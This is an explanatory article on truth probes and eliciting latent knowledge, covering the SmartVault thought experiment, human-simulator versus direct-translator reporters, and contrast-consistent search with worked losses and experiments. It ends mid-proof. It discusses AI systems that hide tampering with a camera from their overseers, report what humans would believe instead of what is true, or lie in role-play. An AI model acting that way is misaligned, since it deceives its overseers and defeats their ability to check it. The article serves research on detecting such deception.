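# What a Language Model Believes and What a Human Would Believe: Human Simulator and Direct Translator as Rival Directions in Unsupervised Probing

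## Two things a truth probe might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that labels a statement true or false using the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers are a poor guide to the information it holds. The model may repeat a popular mistake or mislead its user even when its internal computation contains the correct answer. AI safety researchers want to read that answer directly, especially on questions where they have no other way to check the model's output.

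People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and predicting what a person will write next is easier with a good estimate of what that person believes. So a capable model may compute both whether a statement is true, as far as the model can tell, and whether people would think it is true. These two answers agree on almost everything people can check, so a probe with a perfect score on checkable statements could be reading either one. The answers differ on questions people can't check, which are the ones the probe was meant for.

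### Activations, directions and credences

A language model breaks the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list at the final token, written h, can carry information about the whole sentence because the model has processed all of it by then. For example, h can encode that the sentence is in English, that it is about geography, and perhaps that it is true. A property of the input that the model represents in this way is called a feature. Many features seem to vary along a direction, meaning a line in the space of activations, and a position further along the line means more of the feature.

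A linear probe reads such a feature with a weighted sum. It computes

p = σ(w · (h − m))

where m is the average activation over the training statements, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w are the direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which uses the Paris sentence as an example, follows a typical recipe: collect final-token activations for many labelled statements, fit w on 70 per cent of them so that p comes out high for the true ones and low for the false ones, and test on the rest.

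*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to Alain and Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the activations of two image-recognition networks, and dates its use on the truth of statements to Azaria and Mitchell in 2023. It also reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes of this kind failed even on negated sentences, which led Marks and Tegmark to suspect that the probes had picked up features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

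Later work has not settled on a single "truth direction" either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models show one more strongly. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites evidence that probes carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail between dissimilar ones, which suggests that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

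*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason not to read p as a credence, a degree of belief that runs from 0 (certain the statement is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure, or that this probe cannot distinguish true from false statements in these activations. The paper also objects to treating correct labels as a stand-in for the model's knowledge. If a model never learned some fact, the label "true" is still correct but carries no information about the model.

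Truth probes are meant to find latent knowledge, which is information that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily state. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report this information when people cannot check the answer.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a story about an AI that protects a diamond from thieves. The AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate the machinery, so the AI searches for plans. Its main component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries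 out the plan whose predicted video that model rates highest.

The owner can follow some of these plans from start to finish. Others are too complicated to follow, and some of those that end with a diamond on the screen may put a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The owner would see the same picture as if the real diamond were still there. Extra cameras would help until a plan fooled all of them.

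We can say the predictor "knows" about the tampering because it predicted the video correctly. If a plan works by hijacking the camera, the footage after the hijacking no longer depends on the room in the usual way, and a predictor with no trace of the hijacking in its computation would have predicted different footage. Christiano and colleagues use informal criteria for knowledge rather than a formal definition: the question concerns something concrete in the world, the model can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation tracks the fact and thereby improves its predictions. They then consider only cases so clear that nobody would dispute the word "knows".

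Their obvious first remedy is to give the predictor a second output, a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, they would have a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and write down the correct answers, and then adjust the reporter until its answers match. They would hope for easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that a reporter that is right about simple plans will also be right about plans that nobody can follow.

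Two different reporters would pass this training. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both use a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, some of which depend on others, that can be used to compute how probable each value of a variable is given the evidence. The two nets need not have the same variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

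The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's points and sets the human's variable to match. It fills in what the human *should* believe, given everything the predictor has worked out. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, which are what a person would have. It applies the human's own style of inference to them and fills in what the human *would* believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still defines both terms in nearly the same way.

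A little notation shows why training cannot choose between them. Write z for everything the predictor has worked out about a plan, and o(z) for the part of it that a person could see. The direct translator computes some function T(z). The human simulator computes H(o(z)), where H stands for human inference. If people got every training case right, then on every one of them

T(z) = H(o(z)) = the label

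and both reporters have zero error. On a plan that fools the camera, T(z) is "no, the diamond is gone" and H(o(z)) is "yes, there it is". No such plan is in the training set, since nobody could have labelled it correctly. Which reporter emerges then depends on whatever else in the training procedure favours one equally good fit over another, the cost of computation being one possibility that Christiano and colleagues examine at length. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

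The discussion so far has assumed perfect labels, which the human simulator and the direct translator fit equally well. Real labels contain mistakes, and each one favors the human simulator, because it models the person who wrote the labels. When the labeller is fooled, the human simulator matches the label by reproducing the wrong answer, and the direct translator is penalized for giving the right one. Even rare mistakes can matter. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 does no harm, but getting a billion examples without a single mistake requires an error rate of about one in a billion.

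How much label errors matter is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best explanation of the labels would always involve the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside because they saw several ways to make them rare, and because the human simulator and the direct translator would fit the labels equally well even if there were no errors. This seems reasonable when the question is whether a diamond is still in a vault. It seems less reasonable for general knowledge, where a labeller's mistakes are often ones that everybody makes, so checking the labels against a second labeller will not find them.

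### From a reporter to a probe

The same ambiguity applies to probes. The model-belief direction in a language model's activations tracks what the model itself takes to be true, and is the counterpart of the direct translator. The human-belief direction tracks what a typical human would take to be true, and is the counterpart of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mention this worry in passing when discussing researchers who inspect a network's individual neurons (single entries in its activations). Someone looking for the neuron that stands for "there is a diamond" might find the one for "the human thinks there is a diamond". They thought careful inspection might rule out this mistake in such a simple case, but expected much more trouble where a familiar concept corresponds to a complicated function of the network's internals.

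The analogy is imperfect because a reporter does its own computation, so it could simulate a human even if the predictor contained no model of people. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which cannot simulate anyone. It can find the human-belief direction only if the language model has already computed what people would think, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to pick up. That is a modest assumption for a model trained on human writing. Finding the model-belief direction requires a similar assumption, that the model has computed whether the statement is true and represents the result just as simply.

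Labels can bias a probe towards human beliefs, just as they can bias a reporter. If members of the public label the training statements and most of them mark a popular myth as true, the weights that best fit those labels will lean towards the human-belief direction. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from a closely related problem with how language models themselves learn. A model that learns to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and one that learns to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They proposed looking for the knowledge in the activations without using any labels.

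Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe using logical consistency instead of human labels, so labelling mistakes cannot bias the training. CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair, which is two copies of the question, one with the answer Yes and one with No. The probe is trained to give confident and opposite answers to the two copies, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true.

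That removes the pull towards the human-belief direction, but the direction still exists. Someone who believes that cats are mammals also rejects the claim that they are not, so a feature that tracks this person's beliefs follows the same consistency rule as truth. Christiano and colleagues had already imagined a bad reporter that passes consistency checks by tailoring its answers to them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) applies the worry to probes. It expects that more sophisticated searches for the marks of knowledge will still turn up simulations of what other entities know. This is a hypothesis about future methods, which the paper's experiments could not establish.

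### Five candidates

A direction that sorts statements into something like true and false could be tracking the model's credence or a typical human's, but it could also be tracking the truth itself, the belief of whoever is speaking in the text, or what the model is about to output. Three statements are enough to distinguish these five possibilities.

The easy fact is the Paris sentence, spoken by a tour guide, and the prompt tells the model to answer every question falsely. The common misconception is that the polygraph accurately detects dishonesty, and the speaker is a psychologist debunking it. It comes from a list of popular psychological myths that *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) puts to language models. The claim nobody can check is that an even number of pigeons was alive in Paris on the day the Bastille fell, and the speaker is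 a character in a novel who swears to having counted them. In the last two cases, the prompt asks for an honest answer. The entries below are expectations for a well-read model, not measurements.

| What the direction tracks | Paris is in France | The polygraph works | An even number of pigeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | true | false | true or false, and nobody can find out which |
| The model's credence | near 1 | near 0 | about 0.5 |
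| A typical human's credence | near 1 | well above 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| The speaker's belief | true | false | true |
| The model's coming output | "false" | "false" | "unknown" |

The pigeon example separates truth from what anyone believes. There was a definite number of pigeons, so the statement is true or false, but neither the model nor anyone else has evidence about it, and no probe could extract an answer that the model does not have. Truth also differs from the model's belief whenever the model is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements and then applied to the model's own answers. The probes' scores helped predict whether the model would take an answer back. The researchers suggest that such probes may capture the model's own judgement at the time, which can differ from the facts.

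Only the polygraph question separates the typical human from the model, and only if the model has absorbed the psychological literature better than the public has. Most questions in TruthfulQA, a well-known test of factual accuracy, are of this type. *HalluLens* (2025) describes TruthfulQA's 817 questions as targeting falsehoods that are common in training data and that a model may have picked up by imitating human text. When a model does repeat one of these falsehoods, its upcoming output agrees with the typical human's belief, so the question no longer distinguishes the two.

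A text can feature a speaker whose views are very different from most people's, and a model has to keep track of those views to continue the text. The speaker's belief is therefore distinct from the typical human's, though the two are easy to confuse because both belong to people. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such views affect a truth probe's readings. They had the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 play historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and collected falsehoods that each figure would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also collected falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

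Even after extra training on in-character answers, the accepted falsehoods rose by only 0.05 on a scale where the model's typical false statement sits at 0 and its typical true one at 1. Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a direction that separates what the figure would endorse from what it would not. This direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction. So in this model, at least, the speaker's view and the truth-like feature differ. It is less clear whether that feature should be called a belief, and Sturgeon and colleagues say their probes may be tracking how coherent or how likely a statement is.

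That caveat leads to the last row. A language model basically estimates how likely each possible next token is, and likely text is often true. One of the data sets that Marks and Tegmark assembled for work on truth probes contains only non-factual text, and the probe's task is to classify whether the model rates a token as likely or unlikely. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) fits probes to this set and then tests them on true and false statements. How well they transfer depends on which internal quantities the probe reads. If a probe trained only on likelihood can classify these statements well, then high accuracy on them does not prove that a probe reads truth.

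### How much the simulated human knows

A human simulator reproduces what people would expect to see and conclude. The definition allows these people to be well informed, even though the name suggests someone who understands little.

Christiano and colleagues arrive at the well-informed simulator by trying to rule out the ignorant one. Suppose the vault's operator deliberately tries to fool the other people watching, and also writes the labels. A person might be able to think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the training case wrong, so training penalizes it. But a reporter that simulates an observer patient enough to check all hundred flaws gets it right.

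If the operator has AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results, the reporter can still simulate a person with the same assistants. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement that followed the report, includes in the human's model of the world everything that people understand at the end of this process, within a limited computation budget. Christiano and colleagues still call the resulting reporter a human simulator, for convenience.

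This weakens the polygraph as a test. Most people believe that lie detectors work, but research psychologists do not. A probe that marks the myth as false is therefore not tracking popular opinion, but it could still be tracking expert opinion, which agrees with a well-read model about the polygraph. To tell those two apart, we need a fact that the model has worked out and that no person has, even with the best advice. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a break-in that exploits some property of transistors to corrupt the computer's memory, under conditions that look harmless because people don't know the physics involved. The direct translator would report the tampering, while even the best-informed human simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

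## How a probe is found by logical consistency

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs only a list of yes-or-no questions and a language model whose weights stay fixed. Each contrast pair contains the same question twice, once ending in "Yes" (the positive half, x+) and once ending in "No" (the negative half, x−). Any other two mutually exclusive answers would also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Burns and colleagues run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token of each.

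### Removing the trace of "Yes" and "No"

The two halves differ in wording as well as truth, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A search without labels could easily find the wording instead of the truth, so CCS normalizes the activations first. It subtracts the average activation of all the positive halves from the activation of each one, then does the same for the negative halves.

Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

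| Text | Activation | Average for its half | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a cat a mammal? Yes | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Is a cat a mammal? No | (−5, −1) | (−5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is a cat a fish? Yes | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Is a cat a fish? No | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) | (0, 1) |

The subtraction removes the wording and leaves only truth because "Yes" is right for one question and wrong for the other. If "Yes" were right for both, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the subtraction would remove truth too.

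*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this argument and then tests milder imbalances on real data. Accuracy dropped considerably once the correct answers were split 20 to 80 on film reviews, and 10 to 90 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues had balanced all their data sets, which requires labels. Some of the questions that matter most for safety are very unbalanced. If someone asks whether each plan an AI proposes would be catastrophic for humanity, the right answer should nearly always be no.

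Even with balanced data, the subtraction removes only the most conspicuous difference between the halves. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes the next most conspicuous difference is knowledge. It could be something else, and in later experiments researchers planted distracting features in the text to test whether the search would find them.

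### The loss, worked for one pair

The probe has the same form as a supervised one, p(x) = σ(w · h + b), where h is now the normalized activation and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. Without labels, training needs some other measure of how badly the probe is doing. CCS adds two terms:

consistency = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The confidence term is small when at least one score is close to zero. Here are both terms for the pair about cats and mammals, under five possible probes.

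| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The second and third rows show why CCS has two terms. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent, and one that answers 0 to everything has a perfect confidence term, but neither has learned anything. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues ran the training from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). In the first row this average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

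The last row has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer. Reversing the direction w (and b with it) turns every score p into 1 − p, which for a consistent probe swaps the two scores in each pair. The loss therefore determines a line but not which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues resolved this by scoring each test set both ways and reporting the higher accuracy. This takes only one bit of information, but that bit comes from the labels, and no probe can then score below 50 per cent.

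They also describe a way to find which end means "true" without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must land at the false end. They did not use this method in their evaluation. It would identify which end means "accepted", but not whether the model or a human accepts the statement, since a person who believes one statement and rejects the other also rejects the claim that both are true.

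### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models from before ChatGPT: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The ten data sets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, whether one sentence follows from another, the endings of short stories, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from most of the data sets, with 60 per cent for training and 40 per cent for testing, and each came in about nine phrasings.

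CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Prompting the models directly averaged 67.2 per cent, after the answers were adjusted to split evenly between the two options, and a probe trained on the correct labels averaged 83.7 per cent. These averages exclude T0, which was trained on nine of the ten data sets. CCS was also less sensitive to phrasing than direct prompting. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the tasks, so what CCS found was not specific to one task.

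In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the models say false things by putting a series of wrong answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the probe reads something other than the model's output, but three other results weaken it. The other five models mostly ignored the wrong answers. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy, rather than the falsehoods. With activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, which writes the output, instead of its encoder, which reads the input, the wrong answers lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent.

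Better evidence came from a version of DeBERTa with prompts that made its outputs nearly useless for the task. On Amazon reviews, the outputs were 71.6 per cent accurate, while CCS was 93.7 per cent accurate.

Neither experiment tests whether the probe reads the model's beliefs or a human's. Absurd claims about the Olympics do not change what a typical human believes about a film review, so a probe on the human-belief direction would ignore them too. People can also answer the questions in these data sets correctly. In an essay that accompanied the paper, Collin Burns wrote that the work had not shown that CCS could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, recover knowledge beyond what humans have, or catch a model that was actively deceiving someone. He added that it had not shown that models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense. He guessed that the models of the time might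 have a feature for roughly what a human would say is true, and no separate one for what they themselves took to be true.

### How much the consistency term contributes

CCS was appealing because its loss included a property of truth, logical consistency. But Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, without using logical consistency. They subtracted the negative half of each normalized pair from the positive half and applied PCA to the differences. This scored 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS. Scott Emmons, a machine-learning researcher, drew attention to this comparison and concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's success.

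That does not quite make consistency irrelevant, because PCA on differences rewards it too. Let u and v be the positions of the positive and negative halves along some direction. Both average zero after normalization, so the spread of their difference is

Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last makes the total larger when u and v have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose.

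In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each of the two loss terms in turn to measure them separately. They used Llama-2-7b, five data sets on which CCS works well, and a slightly different confidence term that rewards scores near 1 as well as near 0.

| Data set | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
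| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term was meant only to rule out the probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem ruled that probe out in other ways, such as fixing the length of w, but the consistency term alone still did badly. They found that the confidence term also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, a probe trained only for confidence had an average cosine above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation.

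They explain that consistency means little along a direction where the data hardly varies. All the scores there are close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. A better criterion is *relative* consistency, which requires the sum of the two halves to be small compared with how much the halves vary. Schouten and Bloem turned this into a problem with an exact solution, which matches CCS in accuracy and does not depend on a random starting point.

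This matters more than the few points of accuracy at stake when choosing between the model-belief and human-belief directions. If both directions are consistent, the pull towards high variance favours whichever is more salient in the contrast pairs, and nothing in the method ensures that this is the model's own belief.

### Many accurate probes

Fabien Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J to test whether the probe it finds is special, keeping only data sets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. In one comparison, he used untrained probes with random weights. Their accuracy was surprisingly high, partly because the scoring rule uses whichever of a probe's two signs gives the higher accuracy. Trained probes were more accurate, but their advantage over random probes was smaller than their advantage over coin-flipping.

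Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from about 92% to 91%. Ordinary CCS runs from different random starts tended to find similar directions, even though many other directions are also accurate.

It is tempting to read this as 20 different notions of truth. Another of Roger's results suggests otherwise. Deleting a single direction, the difference between the average true and the average false activation, brought both CCS and supervised probes down to chance. Twenty perpendicular directions can each lean a little towards the same one: if they share it equally, each has a cosine of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with it. When little else varies along a probe's direction, a lean of that size may be enough to classify well. (Deleting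 a difference of averages disables linear classifiers on many kinds of data, so the result may owe more to geometry than to language models.)

Roger also checked the loss on questions the probes had not seen. A probe that answers 0.4 to everything has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, the lowest possible for a constant answer. Some trained probes had a higher loss than that. They fitted the training pairs closely but were overconfident on new ones, often scoring both halves of a pair as true or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because the final answer averages the two halves, and a confident correct score usually outweighed a less confident wrong one. So the probes could be accurate without the logical consistency that was supposed to identify truth.

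### CCS on later models and harder questions

CCS gives uneven results on newer models. Schouten and Bloem tested it on Llama-2-7b with nine data sets, using 30 random starts for each. It scored 99 per cent on the locations of cities but 54 per cent, barely above chance, on whether one sentence follows from another. On some of the others, accuracy varied by ten points or more from one start to the next. They trace these failures to pairs that differ in several ways at once, so that no single feature stands out.

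*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with a newer label-free method. CCS scored 67 per cent on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 63 on TruthfulQA and 53 on Alpaca, while the newer method scored 77, 90.9 and 68. The CCS figures are generous because they use the best layer and the better sign on each benchmark. Many TruthfulQA questions target popular misconceptions, so a probe that had found the human-belief direction would do badly on them. A probe that had learned little would also do badly, and CCS did poorly on Alpaca too, so we can't tell from the TruthfulQA score alone which of these happened.

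Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, tested CCS on simple factual statements about topics absent from its training data. It averaged 84.8 per cent accuracy, ten points below a supervised probe. They also had Llama 3 play roles that gave it a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. CCS distinguished the lies from the honest replies 73 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for their own supervised method. Even the higher score doesn't show whether a probe tracks what the model believes or what a human would believe, because anyone who reads the whole prompt also knows about the termites.

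### One direction or several

Bürger and colleagues' main subject was the geometry of truth in the activations. They wanted to explain why probes trained on statements like "The city of Bhopal is in India" fail on statements containing "not". Their answer is that truth varies along two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ g + τ s q

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction g points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction q points from false to true for affirmative statements and the other way for negated ones.

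Among affirmative statements, true and false differ along g + q, so that is roughly the direction a probe trained on them will learn. Among negated statements they differ along g − q. Applying the first direction to the second kind of statement gives

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If the two directions are equally strong, the result is zero and the probe is useless on negated statements. If q is stronger, the probe gets them systematically backwards.

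Both cases occur in the same model, at different depths. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the polarity-sensitive direction dominates in the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where probes trained on affirmative statements mislabel almost every negated one. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions are about equally strong. In later layers, the general direction dominates and the probes work on both kinds of statement. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe an intermediate stage of the model's processing.

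The formula puts "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is not in India" at opposite positions along g but at the same position along q. The consistency term rejects q because both statements get the same score. The test can therefore rule out a feature that matches truth only on affirmative sentences, but it can't rule out the human-belief direction, along which the two statements also get opposite scores.

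*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a simple factual statement makes the best truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without it. Probes that were nearly perfect on single facts also did much worse when the model had to count how many cities in a list belonged to a given country. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) fitted a separate axis to each category of fact in fourteen small models. The axes were arranged similarly across models, with agreement averaging about 0.8 after a correction for measurement noise. This looks more like a family of related directions than a single one, which gives a label-free search more than one accurate direction to find.

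### Polarity-aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses CCS to check whether a model's internal representations separate harmful claims from safe ones. It pairs each harmful statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts, and the probe scores each one.

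Their contradiction index multiplies the scores for accepting both statements, multiplies the scores for rejecting both, and adds the results:

CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

If the probe scores the safe statement 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and the harmful one 0.11 and 0.89, the index is 0.17. If all four scores are 0.5, the index is 0.5. A companion measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting the safe statement gets about the same score as rejecting the harmful one. It turns negative when the probe's scores favor the safe statement under one answer and the harmful statement under the other.

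They applied this to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Larger models separated the statements more accurately, and models trained to follow instructions gave more stable results. In a control test, they replaced "not" in the negated statements with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse for the models that had separated the statements well and stayed about the same for the others, which suggests the better models were responding to the negation itself and not just to an extra word.

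The sign problem also arises here. Swapping the scores of the safe and harmful statements in the example leaves the index at 0.17, so a model that coherently accepted the stereotype would score just as well. The measures also don't distinguish what the model accepts from what it expects a considerate person to accept. A considerate person would agree with the safe statement and reject the harmful one, so a direction that tracked their views would score well on both measures.

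## Why a human's beliefs pass the same consistency test

CCS searches for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its denial. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides the model's own knowledge would behave this way. The argument against that hope has four premises.

1. Truth obeys logical rules. If a statement is true, its denial is false.
2. A coherent believer's credences obey the same rules. Someone who gives a statement a credence of 0.9 gives its denial 0.1.
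3. A capable language model represents the beliefs of at least one coherent believer other than itself, such as a typical human, in a form that a probe can read.
4. The search has nothing to go on except the rules.

It follows that the search has no grounds for picking the model's own beliefs over the other believer's.

### Testing the premises

It is hard to dispute that truth obeys logic when statements have a definite answer. This is less certain for "France is hexagonal", one of several sentences that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give as examples of the debatable or ambiguous. CCS looks for the model's credences, so those have to obey the rules too. In *Discussion* (2023), a forum post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that they do. Computing even approximately coherent probabilities takes a great deal of computation,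 and they suspect that a superintelligence able to overpower everyone else would be easier to build than one with a mostly coherent picture of the world. If they are right, CCS might miss the model's beliefs altogether, which weakens CCS and leaves the argument against it standing.

The claim that people are coherent believers assumes very little if negation is the only consistency rule. People who think the polygraph works rarely also think that it doesn't. Under stricter rules, their beliefs would have to be more coherent to pass the test.

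The main reason to think a model represents such a believer is that doing so would be useful to it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model predicting text from the internet would benefit from features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. There is also some direct evidence, such as the direction Sturgeon and colleagues found for what a historical figure would endorse. *Discussion* reports an experiment in which researchers built a set of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and tried to show that CCS would discover the beliefs of someone with that stance. They got inconsistent predictors with low accuracy. Most of the researchers still put 90 to 95 per cent on their original hypothesis (one said 75), though they were less confident than before. The failure doesn't show that the model lacks such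 beliefs, because the experiment tested whether CCS finds them.

Collin Burns accepted that there would be other truth-like features, but expected so few that researchers could examine them all and identify the one that represents the model's beliefs. Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, doubted this because language models are good at role-play and can capture much of the diversity of human opinion. Even a short list might not help much, since *Discussion* notes that checking which of several plausible candidates is the model's own could be difficult, and that the candidates need not be human. Reasoning about a question often involves imagining a world in which one is wrong about it, so a very capable model might represent an agent almost identical to itself that holds a different belief about the very question being probed.

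The last premise is false of any real search. CCS, for example, also favors directions with high variance. So CCS could still find the model's beliefs, but the argument shows that something other than consistency would explain its success.

### Two believers and their losses

Suppose one probe reads a model's credences perfectly and another reads a typical human's. In the invented numbers below, the human is confidently wrong about the polygraph and right about everything else.

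| Statement | Model's credence | Loss | Human's credence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| A cat is a fish | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Comets are icy objects that orbit the sun | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.93 | 0.0049 |
| Rome is a country | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| The polygraph accurately detects dishonesty | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
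| Average | | 0.0009 | | 0.0016 |

Both believers are coherent, so each gives the denial of a statement 1 minus the credence in the table. The consistency term is therefore zero, which leaves only the confidence term, the square of the smaller of the scores for the statement and its denial. Both average losses are far below 0.2, the lowest loss a probe can reach by giving every statement and denial the same score.

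The human and the model disagree only on the polygraph statement, and there the human has the lower loss. The human is wrong but slightly more confident, and the loss is lower for more confident answers. If the model were less certain and assigned that statement a probability of 0.2, its loss on that row would rise to 0.04 and its average loss to about 0.008, five times the human's average. A well-calibrated but uncertain model can therefore do worse on this test than an overconfident person.

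Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that scores a pair at 0.6 and 0.4 could lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's actual credences are. They conclude that CCS scores can at best show which statements a model accepts, not how strongly. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster does best by reporting its real credence, but applying such a rule requires labels.

### Every yes-or-no feature has a perfect probe

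The table uses two believers, but Farquhar and colleagues proved a result that doesn't depend on belief. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. For example, h(q) could be 1 when the model would answer yes, when a typical human would answer yes, when q has more than ten words, or when a coin flipped for q lands heads. Their first theorem is that, for any such h, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question q with h(q).

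The proof constructs that probe. Let

p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

Then

consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

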